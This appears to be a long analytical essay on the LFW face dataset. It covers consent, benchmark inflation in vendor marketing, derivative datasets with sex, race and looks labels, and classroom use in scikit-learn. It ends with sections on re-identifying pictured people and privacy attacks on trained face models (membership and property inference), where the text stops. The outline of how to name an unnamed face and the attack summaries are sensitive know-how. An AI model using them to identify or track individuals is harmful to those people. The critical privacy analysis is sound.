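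Among the 50 web domains that supply the most pictures, 60% of the samples come from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Even if all of those sites allowed it, a curator would have permission to copy the files but would not know what the people in them had agreed to.

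## From research benchmark to test of commercial products

In LFW's first few years, companies had little reason to advertise how their products did on it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), a study of how researchers used LFW and two other datasets of people, gives the best reported result by 2010 as 84.5%. A product that got nearly one comparison in six wrong would have been hard to sell, and even that result came from the easiest version of the test, which lets developers train on outside pictures.

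### How scores approached 100%

| Date | Result | Accuracy on LFW | Wrong answers in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Best reported | 84.5% | 930 |
| 2014 | DeepFace (Facebook) | 97.35% | 159 |
| January 2015 | Megvii | 99.50% | 30 |
| December 2015 | Sighthound | 99.79% | about 13 |
| 2021 | Best reported | 99.9% | about 6 |

DeepFace was the first well-known face recognition system to use deep learning (training a neural network with many layers). Facebook's researchers trained it on four million pictures of more than 4,000 of the site's users. Raji and Fried report that it cut the previous best system's error by 27%, so that system must have been about 96.4% accurate. Most of the improvement since 2010 had therefore come before DeepFace, although Raji and Fried describe the years before it as a stall.

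Much of the later progress came from collecting more faces. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015), in *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, estimate that training sets grew a hundredfold between 2010 and 2014. The three were engineers at Megvii, the Chinese company behind the Face++ recognition service, and had gathered five million pictures of about 20,000 celebrities from the web. They trained the same simple network on random groups of 4,000 to 16,000 of these people. Accuracy on LFW rose steadily with the size of the group, while more sophisticated methods added little.

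Megvii's researchers also tried adding people to the training data, starting with those who had the most pictures. Accuracy peaked at 10,000 people and then fell, because adding people with only a few pictures made the network slightly worse. Megvii's final system used the top 10,000, which left out about half of the people whose faces the company had collected.

By 2021, programs had almost no room left to improve on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Peng and colleagues give 99.9% as the best result, which is about what a flawless program would score given the known errors in the dataset's labels.

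### Companies on the results page

LFW's creators listed results on the dataset's website. Peng and colleagues used archived copies of the site to estimate when each result appeared. Three of the 38 results added before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

High scores only partly explain the change. The change history of Labeled Faces in the Wild lists commercial results from VisionLabs, Aurora and Face++ between January and March 2014, two months before the Facebook group's result. Aurora announced a score of only 93.24%, according to the vendor announcements listed on Biometric Update's *LFW* page. But near-perfect scores made much better advertising. A customer could understand "99.8%" without knowing anything about the test, and a small company could appear above Google on a university's website.

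In December 2015 the American company Sighthound announced that it ranked first on LFW with 99.79%, ahead of Baidu at 99.77% and Google at 99.63%, according to Biometric Update's *Sighthound boasts LFW benchmark results for its facial recognition software*. Its lead over Baidu was about one pair in 6,000. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of such a high score is about 0.06 percentage points, three times the gap, so the ranking of the top two could easily have been luck. The Chinese camera maker Dahua later promoted a "new LFW record" that put it ahead of Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent, according to the trade magazine Professional Security.

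Peng and colleagues found four companies that used their websites to advertise their performance on LFW. One of them, Innovative Technology, reported an accuracy of 99.88%. A program that made no mistakes would get exactly this score, because some of the dataset's labels are wrong.

### What a perfect score would prove

An LFW score combines two kinds of error, accepting strangers and rejecting genuine pairs. The false match rate counts only the first kind:

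false match rate = strangers wrongly accepted ÷ all pairs of strangers compared.

A program with six wrong answers in 6,000 scores 99.9%, but a customer who sees only that score cannot tell which kind of error it made. Its measured false match rate is zero if all six errors were rejected genuine pairs, and 6/3,000, or 0.2%, if all six were accepted pairs of strangers.

Even with no errors, the test is too small to show that false matches are rare enough for a large search. Liao, in *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition*, pointed out that the standard test has only 3,000 pairs of different people. Suppose a product gets all of them right. If its true false match rate is p, and the pairs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

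(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001.

A product with a perfect result could therefore still have a false match rate of up to about 0.1%. If the police used it to search a gallery containing one picture of each of LFW's 5,749 people for someone who is not among them, a 0.1% rate would produce 5,749 × 0.001 ≈ 5.7 false matches on average.

This is an upper limit, and the product may be far better. But very different products are likely to get the same perfect result.

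| True false match rate | Chance of no false matches in LFW's test | Average false matches in a search of 5,749 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 0.57 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 0.06 |

The independence assumption is not quite true. Each of the ten test subsets has about 575 people to fill the 600 places in its different-person pairs, so some people must appear more than once. This probably makes the real uncertainty somewhat larger. The average of 5.7 assumes that the rate for LFW's random pairs also holds for the faces in the search, but it doesn't require the comparisons within the search to be independent.

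LFW is often too easy a test, because most of its pairs of strangers are simple to tell apart. A program drew the pairs at random, so many differ obviously in age, sex or hair. Fine-grained LFW, a variant described on the LFW home page, replaces these pairs with 3,000 pairs of people who look alike. Its rationale is that a determined impostor would choose a victim with a similar face.

In the paper that announced the 99.50% score, Zhou and colleagues also tested Megvii's system on a harder task, matching Chinese identity photographs, with the threshold set so that only one pair of strangers in 100,000 would be accepted as a match. The system recognised 66% of the genuine pairs, so it would have turned away about a third of legitimate users. People could correctly judge 90% of the cases it got wrong. The engineers attributed many of the failures to ageing, which their web pictures hardly covered,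 and noted that faces on the web come mostly from celebrities, who tend to be young, smiling and wearing make-up. They concluded that their "beyond human" system did not meet the needs of the application. In the same month, LFW's creators updated the company's commercial result on the website.

Raji and Fried contrast high benchmark scores with eight trials of facial recognition in London between 2016 and 2018, in which 96% of the people flagged as suspects were the wrong people. That figure is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false match rate. Even a low false match rate can produce more false alarms than correct matches when hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watch list. Police use facial recognition under these conditions, and an LFW score gives them little idea of what to expect.

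Some researchers responded by building larger tests. Hsu, in *One Million Faces Challenge Even the Best Facial Recognition Algorithms*, reports that one of MegaFace's creators complained that LFW gave the impression that face recognition was solved. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2016) describes searches for the right face among up to a million others. This is a much better test of identification, but it required photographs of more people who had not consented.

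### The 2019 disclaimer

LFW's creators had once been more optimistic about what a score meant. In 2008, Huang and colleagues described performance on LFW as "generalizable to performance in an end-to-end recognition system". They probably meant that a program that worked on faces straight from an ordinary detector could be built into a complete system with little extra work, but the claim was still encouraging for anyone with a product to test.

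In 2019 the creators added a disclaimer to the home page. They warned that nobody should use LFW "to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose", and gave four reasons.

- A good score on pairs is a poor guide to how well a program searches a gallery, as the calculation above shows.
- LFW represents many groups poorly, so a program could fail badly on them and lose almost nothing in the overall score.
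- The dataset is too small for firm conclusions about any of these groups separately, even those that do appear. Researchers can't solve this by analysing the existing results more carefully.
- Poor lighting, extreme poses, covered faces and low resolution are not a major part of LFW, though they are common in pictures from security cameras.

The creators say they published LFW to help researchers make progress, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They point companies to NIST's vendor tests.

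Peng and colleagues observe that the disclaimer has no legal weight. The creators had released LFW without a licence, so a company that downloaded it had not agreed to any terms against advertising its score. The disclaimer is also only advice about what a score can prove. It doesn't stop a company from advertising a true score and leaving customers to draw the wrong conclusion.

Consumer protection law does bind companies. IntelliVision, one of the four vendors that Peng and colleagues identified, had advertised 99.6% accuracy on LFW. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against the company. The complaint does not mention LFW, but it challenges other claims, including that IntelliVision's accuracy was among the highest on the market. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company's programs were not among NIST's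 top 100 for avoiding false rejections as of December 2023. The company settled, and the FTC now bars it from making claims about accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that the agency announced the final order on 14 January 2025. Such an order protects customers from exaggerated claims, but it gives the people in a test set no say in whether a company uses their faces.

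Researchers kept reporting LFW scores after the disclaimer. Wu and colleagues did so in 2024, and HyperAI's undated leaderboard, *Face Recognition On Lfw*, ranks recent research models that score between about 99.80% and 99.87%, a difference of four pairs. It is unclear how many papers and vendors still reported LFW scores in 2025 and 2026. A company that wants to prove its accuracy can now get better evidence from NIST.

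### Whether consent to publicity covers product testing

Any consent one might infer from a news photograph is a weak basis for research, and a weaker one for testing commercial products, because the benefit goes first to a particular company.

Commercial testing seems to have done little direct harm to most of the people in LFW. A company's test exposes them no more than a researcher's does, and news photography is itself a business, so nobody in an agency picture could have expected that no one would profit from it. But people can reasonably care about what their faces help to sell. Someone might be happy to help scientists understand face recognition and still object to helping a company market it to the police, and we can't infer their views on either from the fact that they posed for a news photographer.

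Restricting LFW to research would not have settled this. Researchers at Facebook developed DeepFace and researchers at Megvii developed the 99.50% system, and both groups published research papers about technology their employers could use. A consent form that said only "for research" would have covered both. The people pictured would have needed to know who could test which systems on their photos, and whether the results could appear in advertising.

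The creators' reply, that they published LFW for the research community, seems a fair account of what they intended. They could not have controlled what companies did with downloaded copies, but they did control the results page, and in 2014 Huang and colleagues set rules that let them omit results when they could not tell how a program had been trained. Their report covers two "unforeseen uses" of the dataset, both about training methods, but not commercial testing, although three companies had joined the page earlier that year. When the creators addressed commercial testing in 2019, they warned customers not to trust the scores too much, but did not ask whether the people in the photographs would have agreed to help sell the products.

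## Uses other than face recognition

To prepare LFW for comparing pairs of photographs, its creators had to find the faces, crop them to one size, name them and remove duplicates. That work is just as useful to a researcher who wants to estimate ages or detect smiles, or to a teacher who needs pictures for a statistics class. The dataset was free, and anyone could use it without asking permission. As Peng and colleagues point out, a dataset can be used for one task and adapted for many others. Sharing it means less work for researchers, but also for anyone building a version that the people pictured might object to.

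### How a test set became raw material

Researchers first changed LFW to improve face recognition itself. Programs compare faces more accurately when the eyes and mouth are always in the same place, so several groups "aligned" the pictures by shifting and rotating them. The LFW home page, which Huang and colleagues maintain, offers three aligned versions, including LFW-a, which was made with a commercial alignment program. Hassner explains in *Labeled Faces in the Wild-a (LFW-a)* that it keeps the original folder structure so that users can swap one version for the other. LFW-a therefore also keeps people's names, which LFW uses to label its folders and files.

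Fixed file names also let researchers publish facts about the pictures without republishing them, since anyone who has LFW can match the facts to the faces. Neeraj Kumar and colleagues at Columbia University scored the faces for describable traits, because two pictures that differ on many traits probably show different people. In September 2011 LFW's creators added a link to these scores for every picture. The scores were meant to help recognise faces, but other researchers soon treated guessing the traits as a separate task.

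### What Peng and colleagues counted

To estimate the extent of this reuse, Peng and colleagues collected 7,732 papers that cited LFW or one of its derivative datasets and drew a sample of 400. One of them reviewed the sample and found that 152 papers, or 38%, had used the data rather than only mentioned it. If that share holds for the whole collection, about 2,900 papers had used LFW or a derivative by the end of 2020. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some papers and some derivatives.

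Peng, Mathur and Narayanan identified 20 derivatives of LFW. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had counted at least 14, seven of them free to download. Nobody keeps a register of derivatives, and several have no name, so the only way to find them is to read the papers.

The study sorts derivatives by the kind of change that can raise an ethical question. Its counts cover 41 derivatives of the LFW, MS-Celeb-1M and Duke MTMC datasets.

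| Kind of change | Derivatives of all three datasets | Example from LFW |
|---|---|---|
| New application | 21 | Masks added to the faces |
| Pre-trained models | 6 | None found |
| New annotations | 7 | Labels for sex, race or "attractiveness" |
| Other processing | 10 | Aligned or cropped faces |

The numbers add up to more than 41 because some derivatives belong in more than one row. A pre-trained model is an already trained network that others can download and use. All the pre-trained models in the study were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which has hundreds of times more pictures than LFW. Peng and colleagues stress that a derivative can raise an ethical question without being unethical. Even cropping can raise one, for example if the cropping program works less well on some groups of people.

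The most troubling derivatives were rarely used in the sample. Two papers used LFWA, a version with labels for people's looks, and none used LFW+, which added children. The original dataset accounted for 105 uses and LFW-a for 14. However, the study recorded which dataset each paper used, not what the paper used it for. A researcher can use the original pictures to train a program to guess people's sex, so the share of LFW research unrelated to face recognition remains unknown.

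### Labels for people's looks

LFWA attaches 40 yes-or-no labels to each of LFW's 13,233 pictures, about 529,000 in total. *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (Han, Jain and colleagues, 2017) lists the same 40 labels for CelebA. Some describe things anyone can see in the picture, such as eyeglasses, a hat or a necktie. Others are opinions about the person, including "Attractive", "Chubby", "DoubleChin" and "BigNose".

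Programs generated the Columbia scores, which cover 73 traits, or about 966,000 values for the whole dataset. This is consistent with *MAAD-Face* (2020), which introduced a much larger set of labelled faces and lists over 0.9 million annotations for LFW. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports that researchers also produced a set of 40 labels automatically, by converting existing LFW scores to yes or no. This conversion hides how unsure the program was, because a face that scored just above the cut-off for a double chin gets the same "yes" as one that scored far above it.

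The new information about a named person may be a stranger's opinion of their looks or a program's guess at that opinion. Han and colleagues built a network that agreed with LFWA's "Attractive" label 84% of the time. Since there is no true answer, the network had learned to predict the taste of whoever or whatever produced the labels. Raji and Fried criticize the labels in CelebA, which LFWA also uses. They say "Attractive" is impossible to define consistently, and they object to labels such as "Narrow eyes" and "Big lips", which they see as disguised racial descriptions.

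### Sex guessed from a first name

LFW came without labels for sex, so other researchers added them. The LFW home page links to a short program that sends each person's first name to genderize.io, a web service that estimates whether a name belongs to a man or a woman. The page also links to a more careful set of labels. Mahmoud Afifi and Abdelrahman Abdelhamed made these by starting from the Columbia scores, checking first names with the same service, and looking through the male and female pictures three times to remove mistakes.

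The program uses a person's name as evidence about them and sends it to an outside company. The method also works badly for some of the people in LFW. For Hu Jintao, a program that takes the first word would send the service "Hu", which is his family name. Checking by hand can catch such errors, but the reviewers could only judge how people looked, and nobody asked the people themselves.

For most people in LFW, the label is probably correct and adds no information beyond the original caption. It could be wrong or unwelcome for someone whose name or appearance doesn't match how they live. LFW's creators state that they have not verified the accuracy of the resources they link to.

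### Race labels and LFW+

Han and colleagues wanted to train one network to estimate age, sex and race, but LFW had too few young people for this. They count 209 "subjects" aged 20 or under, although this is probably the number of pictures, since it fits the crowd workers' estimates.

LFW+ extends Labeled Faces in the Wild with more pictures of young people, who appear in under 2% of the original pictures. Researchers searched Google Images for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager" and found about 5,000 relevant pictures. They used a face detector to mark the faces, then removed its mistakes and most of the people who looked older than 20, which left 2,466 pictures. With these added, LFW+ has 15,699 pictures of about 8,000 people, and about 17% of the pictures show young people.

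Three crowd workers then judged each picture. The researchers averaged the three age guesses and used the majority answer for sex and race. Their network agreed with the workers on sex for 96.7% of pictures and on race for 94.9%, where the only options were "Black", "White" and "Other". Its age estimates were off by 4.5 years on average.

The adults from LFW were labeled by race as well as by name. A search for "kid" returns pictures without reliable names, and the paper does not describe collecting any. The children's faces are therefore harder to trace than those in LFW, but the case for using them is weaker. LFW's defenders can at least argue that its subjects had appeared in the news with their names in the captions. A picture found by searching for "baby" might come from a family blog or an advertisement, and a baby cannot consent to appearing in either.

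Han and colleagues mention possible uses that go well beyond better statistics. One is video surveillance, such as automatically detecting people who wear sunglasses or a mask at unusual hours or in unusual places. Another is filtering a face database to find "person(s) of interest with given attributes". They also suggest recommending hairstyles and make-up. A network trained on LFW+ could be used in any of these ways on people who are not in any dataset.

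### Masks and invented views

SMFRD, a dataset released soon after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, includes LFW faces with masks drawn over them. It adds no new facts about anyone, but it gives researchers the masked and unmasked pictures of the same named person that they need to train a program to recognise people in masks. Such a program could make it easier for someone in a hospital to unlock their phone, but it could also identify a protester who covered their face to avoid recognition.

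Peng and colleagues use SMFRD, which came out more than 12 years after LFW, to show how hard it is to foresee what others will do with a dataset. Gebru and colleagues agree that creators cannot anticipate every use or misuse, and LFW's creators could not reasonably have been expected to predict the pandemic that led to SMFRD. Because later uses are hard to foresee, Peng and colleagues want creators to consider restricting a dataset when they release it.

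Researchers have also used LFW to generate images. For LFW3D, they synthesised a front view of each face, using a single 3D surface to approximate the shape of every head. They did this to improve recognition and found that it also helped programs estimate sex. Each synthesised picture is filed under a real person's name, though no photographer took it. The pictures are crude compared with what image generators can make from a single photograph in 2026, but they already went beyond copying what the news agencies had published.

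### Fairness and explanation research

Labels for sex and race can also be used to test programs for bias, which many critics of face recognition would support. A researcher has to know which pictures show women to find out whether a program works as well for women as for men. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic labels, which creators may not have, partly for privacy reasons.

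LFW is a poor dataset for this purpose, however, as its creators' 2019 disclaimer warns. If the shares of pictures that crowd workers labeled as Black and as female were independent, Black women would appear in about 0.085 × 0.225 × 13,233 ≈ 250 pictures. Splitting these by age or lighting soon leaves only a few dozen faces to compare. The people in LFW have therefore been given racial labels that support only weak conclusions about racial bias. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) also found naming errors in LFW and CelebA, which its researchers had to correct before they could compare people with programs.

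Research on how networks reach their answers can rely on less sensitive labels. For example, a researcher who knows which faces wear glasses can test whether some part of a network responds to glasses, without needing labels for name, race or attractiveness.

Peng and colleagues' collection of papers ends in December 2020, and no later count of the same kind seems to exist, so it is hard to say how common these uses were in 2025 and 2026. There is much better evidence that people still use LFW for teaching.

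### The scikit-learn lesson

scikit-learn's *Faces recognition example using eigenfaces and SVMs* is a short program that students can run on their own computers. Its minimum of 70 pictures per person leaves only the 1,288 pictures of the seven political leaders, who are 0.12% of the people in LFW.

The program crops each picture to a rectangle of 125 by 94 pixels around the face and shrinks it to 50 by 37, leaving a list of 1,850 brightness values. It sets aside a quarter of the pictures for testing. It uses the other 966 to compute 150 "eigenfaces", blurry face-like patterns that can be combined in different amounts to approximate any face in the set. Each picture then becomes a list of 150 numbers, one for the amount of each pattern, and a standard classifier learns which lists go with which politician.

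The classifier names 84% of the 322 test pictures correctly, but 146 of them show George W. Bush, so a program that always answered "Bush" would get 45%. The classifier recognises 95% of the pictures of Bush but only 60% of those of Hugo Chávez. This example can teach students about uneven data and why a single accuracy figure can mislead.

The lesson teaches less about modern face recognition. It ends with a note that neural networks would recognize faces much better and that readers should use other software to build them. A newer version, scikit-learn's *Faces recognition example using eigenfaces and kernel approximation*, was in development in November 2026. It uses a different classifier and scores 81%, but it keeps the same seven men, the same minimum of 70 images per person and the same advice to use other software.

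The minimum of 70 pictures per person does not reduce what the student downloads. Scikit-learn's code for fetching the data, *_lfw.py*, first downloads an archive of about 200 megabytes containing everyone's pictures. It unpacks the archive, deletes the compressed copy, and only then counts the files in each person's folder to decide whom to load. The named folders of the 5,742 people it does not load stay on the student's disk.

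If the student sets no minimum, the function also loads everyone. scikit-learn's *fetch_lfw_people* manual page gives the default as 0, and its short example loads the full dataset and prints the first five names.

Many students will not notice any of this. In slides for the University of Sheffield course *COM6018 Data Science with Python*, Barker (2023) tells students that the lab needs no additional data files because the dataset is "built into scikit-learn". Barker describes LFW as pictures of "5,749 famous people", echoing scikit-learn's own description. A lecturer has little reason to doubt a description that comes with the software, and this description makes the download seem harmless.

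### What data minimisation would require

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than a purpose needs. European law requires it in many settings, and it is sensible even where no law applies. The scikit-learn developers could easily apply it to their lesson by offering a separate file with only the pictures of the seven politicians. At one byte per pixel, 1,288 pictures of 50 by 37 pixels take about 2.4 megabytes, roughly 1% of the present download. LFW's creators already offer small subsets on their home page, including one with only the pictures of Bush.

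The seven names could stay, since students can follow the lesson more easily when they see that the program has mistaken Blair for Bush, and heads of government and senior ministers have little ground to complain. Researchers who need the full dataset could still get it by deliberately requesting it.

Developers can test the software without data from real people. Debian's *test_lfw.py*, a copy of scikit-learn's test code, checks the loader on mock data for invented people such as "Onur Lopez". Teachers can also use other datasets. *The eigenfaces example*, another tutorial on the same method, uses the smaller Olivetti faces collection. The stated reason is LFW's large download size, but the choice also happened to favour privacy.

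Software projects have replaced teaching data on ethical grounds before. In October 2020 Olivier Grisel, who wrote the LFW loader, announced that scikit-learn's examples and tests no longer used a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. One of its variables is based on the share of Black residents in each area. Grisel leaned towards keeping the Boston loader and explaining the problem to users. Nunez-Iglesias (2020) replied in *About the Boston housing prices dataset* that a related project, scikit-image, had dropped "Lena", a test picture cropped from a *Playboy* photograph. For two versions the software showed a warning and supplied a picture of an astronaut instead, and then the developers removed Lena altogether. Developers could replace LFW in the same way with modest effort, although they could not recall the copies that students already have.

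### Whether it matters that these uses identify nobody

People who use LFW in these ways can reply that they are not identifying anyone. A program that detects smiles outputs "smiling" or "not smiling", and its developer may never learn whose face it was. This is a good defence of much of the work, since it is hard to see how aligning a person's picture or recording that they wore a hat leaves them worse off. Even a rude label in a research file has probably never caused anyone to lose a job, and no such harm seems to have been documented.

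If a use identifies nobody, it doesn't need names, and nearly all of these versions could have replaced them with numbers. The main exception is guessing sex from first names, which is also one of the less reliable methods. As long as the names remain, anyone who looks up a person in LFW can find out whether a labeller or a program considered them chubby, even though the researcher may have had no interest in that individual.

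A program that guesses race, sex and age does not produce a name, but it can help someone identify people outside its training data by narrowing a search. For example, if a database holds 10,000 people and a fifth of them have each of three independent traits, a search for all three leaves 10,000 × 0.2³ = 80 people. That is few enough for a person with a grudge, or a police force with a vague description, to check by hand.

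Raji and Fried also criticize facial analysis more broadly, connecting it with physiognomy, the discredited belief that a face reveals character. They cite programs that claim to detect criminality or sexual orientation. Most of LFW's labels describe visible features, such as a big nose, rather than character. The criticism fits "Attractive" better, because that label presents a matter of taste as a measurement. LFW can't fairly be blamed for research on criminality that used other pictures, but it helped make named faces easy to obtain and label.

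Students who meet thousands of named people as a built-in example in scikit-learn may come to think of faces as ordinary data that they can use without asking. This is plausible but hard to measure, and nobody seems to have tested it. But a good teacher could use the same lesson to start a discussion about consent. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends such discussions. It advises users to look for consent problems that their own new use creates, beyond any that the creators described, and warns that taking "no position" on a dataset's ethical questions is still a position. A lecturer could begin the scikit-learn lesson by asking students to open the download folder and count the people the program never used.

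## How people in the dataset can be identified

Every image file in LFW has a person's name on it, but deleting the names would not make the people anonymous. A program can match an unnamed face to a named picture of the same person elsewhere. A model trained on faces can also reveal information about its training pictures to someone who has never seen them.

### Starting from the names

Anyone with free software can turn LFW into a face recognition gallery in an afternoon by computing an embedding for each picture and storing it with the person's name.

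Such a gallery is almost useless for identifying a stranger on the street. It covers only 5,749 people from around the world, so the stranger is almost certainly not among them, and any match would probably be one of the false matches that large searches produce.

LFW is more useful to someone who already has a name. Suppose a man is looking for a woman whose news photograph is in the dataset and who now uses a different name online. Under her old name, he can find a cropped picture of her face, which a human operator has checked to confirm that the name is right. He can submit the picture to a face search engine, a website that looks for other pictures of the same face, and may find her current accounts.

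LFW adds nothing to this risk for a head of state, because a web search already finds thousands of named pictures. For the woman in the example, it may be one of the few places that still connect her face with her old name, since many news pages from 2003 have disappeared. The added risk is probably tiny for most people who were in the news once and serious for a few, such as someone hiding from a violent partner. Nobody seems to have documented a case involving LFW, and a determined searcher might find the same picture in a news agency's archive.

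People's names can also be used to find more pictures of them. Cross-Pose LFW, a 2018 variant of the dataset, shows LFW's people from different angles. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, count 3,909 people with at least two pictures in it, compared with 1,680 in LFW. So more than half of the people with a single picture in LFW (at least 2,229) have more pictures in Cross-Pose LFW. Its makers presumably found these by searching for the names. A few may show other people with the same name, but the count suggests that even people with one picture in LFW are often easy to find online.

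The pictures are now more than 20 years old, which gives some protection. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, report a specialised recogniser's errors on several tests of 6,000 pairs. It got about 10 pairs wrong on LFW, about 100 on a test with photographs taken 30 years apart, and about 270 on Cross-Age LFW, which pairs pictures of LFW's people at different ages. These error rates are still low, but a search of millions of faces needs a much stricter threshold than a test on pairs, so it would miss more of the people who had aged.

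Ageing probably protects people best if they were children in the picture. It protects others less than the test results suggest, because a searcher doesn't have to match photographs taken two decades apart. A picture from 2003 may match a wedding photograph from 2008, which may be labelled with the person's name.

### Starting from an unnamed face

One picture labeled as Debra Messing shows a different woman, whose real name is nowhere in LFW. Someone who wanted to identify her could do it in four steps:

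1. Crop and align the face.
2. Compute the embedding.
3. Compare it with the embeddings of a large collection of other pictures, and keep those above a threshold.
4. Read the label or open the web page that goes with each match, and check whether the name fits what the picture shows.

The same steps work for people at the edges of LFW pictures if their faces are large and clear enough. The creators told users to ignore these people as background. The steps would also work if numbers replaced the names in LFW. This is one reason European law can treat an unnamed face as personal data.

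Wu and colleagues in effect carried out the first three steps when they found that a collection of scraped celebrity photographs included almost half of the people in LFW's test. Microsoft had assembled the original collection from a list of names, so anyone who still had that list could have named many of these people.

The face search engine PimEyes lets members of the public upload a face and see web pages with similar ones, and Clearview AI sells police forces searches of photographs scraped from the web. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many people in LFW these services can identify. A fair test would pick people with only one picture in the dataset, remove their names, and count how often the search results led to the right name. Researchers would also need a good reason to run it on people who never agreed to be in the dataset.

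A searcher can sometimes identify a person in LFW without face recognition. Each file is part of a published photograph and includes some of the background, so an ordinary reverse image search may find the original and its caption. If the names in LFW were replaced with numbers, anyone with an old copy could restore every name by comparing the files. Removing the names this way would protect people much less now than it would have in 2007.

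### Getting information out of trained models

Researchers have also tried to extract information from models without seeing the training pictures. They often test these attacks on LFW because it is free and its pictures resemble personal photographs. These experiments do little harm to the people in LFW because anyone can already download the pictures they recover. The results matter more for people whose private photographs are used in training.

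| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Pictures of a person, and access to a finished model | Whether the person or picture was in the training data |
| Property inference | Updates from a shared training run, and labelled pictures of other people | Whether the pictures behind an update have some trait |
| Reconstruction from gradients | One update, and the model it applies to | The training pictures themselves |
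| Reconstruction from embeddings | A leaked embedding, and access to the recogniser | What the person looks like |

### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic attack for finding out whether a picture was used to train a model. A model that sorts pictures into categories tends to be more confident about pictures it was trained on than about new ones. The attacker trains several imitation models on similar data. Because the attacker knows which pictures went into each imitation, they can train another program to recognise the difference in confidence, then use that program on the real model.

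*Assessing differentially private deep learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2019) tests attacks that try to determine whether a particular picture was used to train a network. The networks were trained to name the 20, 50 or 100 people with the most pictures in LFW. They had at most 720 training pictures and learned to name all of them correctly, which suggests memorisation and makes the attack easier. An attacker who could inspect a network's internal values did much better than one who saw only its answers. Across five datasets, the attacks worked especially well when the data were unbalanced and some categories had few records. Most people in LFW have few pictures, but the experiment included only those with the most.

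Present-day recognisers produce embeddings, not names with a level of confidence, so the attacker has to look for other clues. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's pictures together, and Öztürk and Marcel tested whether they end up closer together than those of people the network has never seen. Given k pictures of a person with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, their simplest measure is the average similarity over all pairs:

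s = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) for all i < j.

They trained 180 recognisers, varying the network, the training method, the length of training and the number of people in the data. They report results as AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen person from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range for the longest training runs.

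| People in the training data | AUC, best single measure | AUC, four measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The test would therefore probably identify who was in a recogniser's training data if the dataset were the size of LFW, but it gives only weak evidence for a recogniser trained on 100,000 people. People pictured in a dataset might want to run the test themselves to find out whether a company had used their faces, but a result with an AUC of 0.7 would not prove that it had. The test also needs at least two pictures of the person, and most people in LFW have only one there, so they would have to supply another.

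Öztürk and Marcel also show that such a test can easily mislead. Pictures of outsiders often come from a different dataset, with more faces in profile or poorer image quality, and these differences spread the embeddings out whether or not the person was in the training data. At the 100,000-person level, they estimate that a change of pose alone could raise the AUC by 0.26, more than the real effect of training. Studies that use LFW's people as the outsiders can have the same problem.

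An attacker may find it easier to work out which dataset a developer used than whether it included a particular person. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) reports an attack on 11 recognisers trained on synthetic faces. The attack identified the synthetic dataset every time, and in 54.5% of cases it also identified the real photographs used to train the image generator. A recogniser can therefore retain traces of a dataset it was never directly trained on.

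### Property inference

In collaborative learning, also called federated learning, several hospitals or phone owners train one model together without pooling their data. Each participant computes how the model should change to fit their own pictures better and shares only this update, called a gradient. Part of the method's appeal is that the pictures never leave their owner's computer.

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that the updates participants share can reveal a good deal about the pictures they train on. The attacker, who is one of the participants, compares the model before and after a round and subtracts their own contribution to get the others' updates. The attacker also collects pictures with and without some trait, such as sunglasses, computes updates from both kinds, and trains a program to tell these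 updates apart. The attacker then uses the program to infer whether the other participants' updates came from pictures with that trait.

In the LFW experiments, two participants trained a network together on a task such as telling men from women. One of them, the attacker, tried to detect whether the other's current batch of 32 pictures showed Black people, Asian people, sunglasses or eyeglasses. Across 16 combinations of task and trait, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0, even though the traits were almost uncorrelated with the task. The network's early layers had still separated the faces by these traits.

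The attack was easier because each batch contained only pictures with the trait or only pictures without it. When there were 12 participants and the attacker could see only the sum of their updates, the AUC fell to about 0.8, and it fell further as more participants joined.

Melis and colleagues also tried to detect a particular person, using FaceScrub, another dataset of named faces. The attacker needed other pictures of that person to train on. For three of the five people tested, the AUC was above 0.8 even when half of the batch showed somebody else. In a harder test, where participants shared updates less often, the attack detected two people but missed two others. The attacker could also see when a person first appeared in the data, which might reveal, for example, whom somebody met on a trip.

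As a defence, the researchers tried a form of differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one participant's contribution. With at most 30 participants, the noise was so strong that the network could not learn to tell men from women in LFW. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) repeated the LFW attack with an attacker who sees only part of the model. It found no pattern in which layers leaked most, so participants can't simply hide those layers.

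### Rebuilding pictures from gradients

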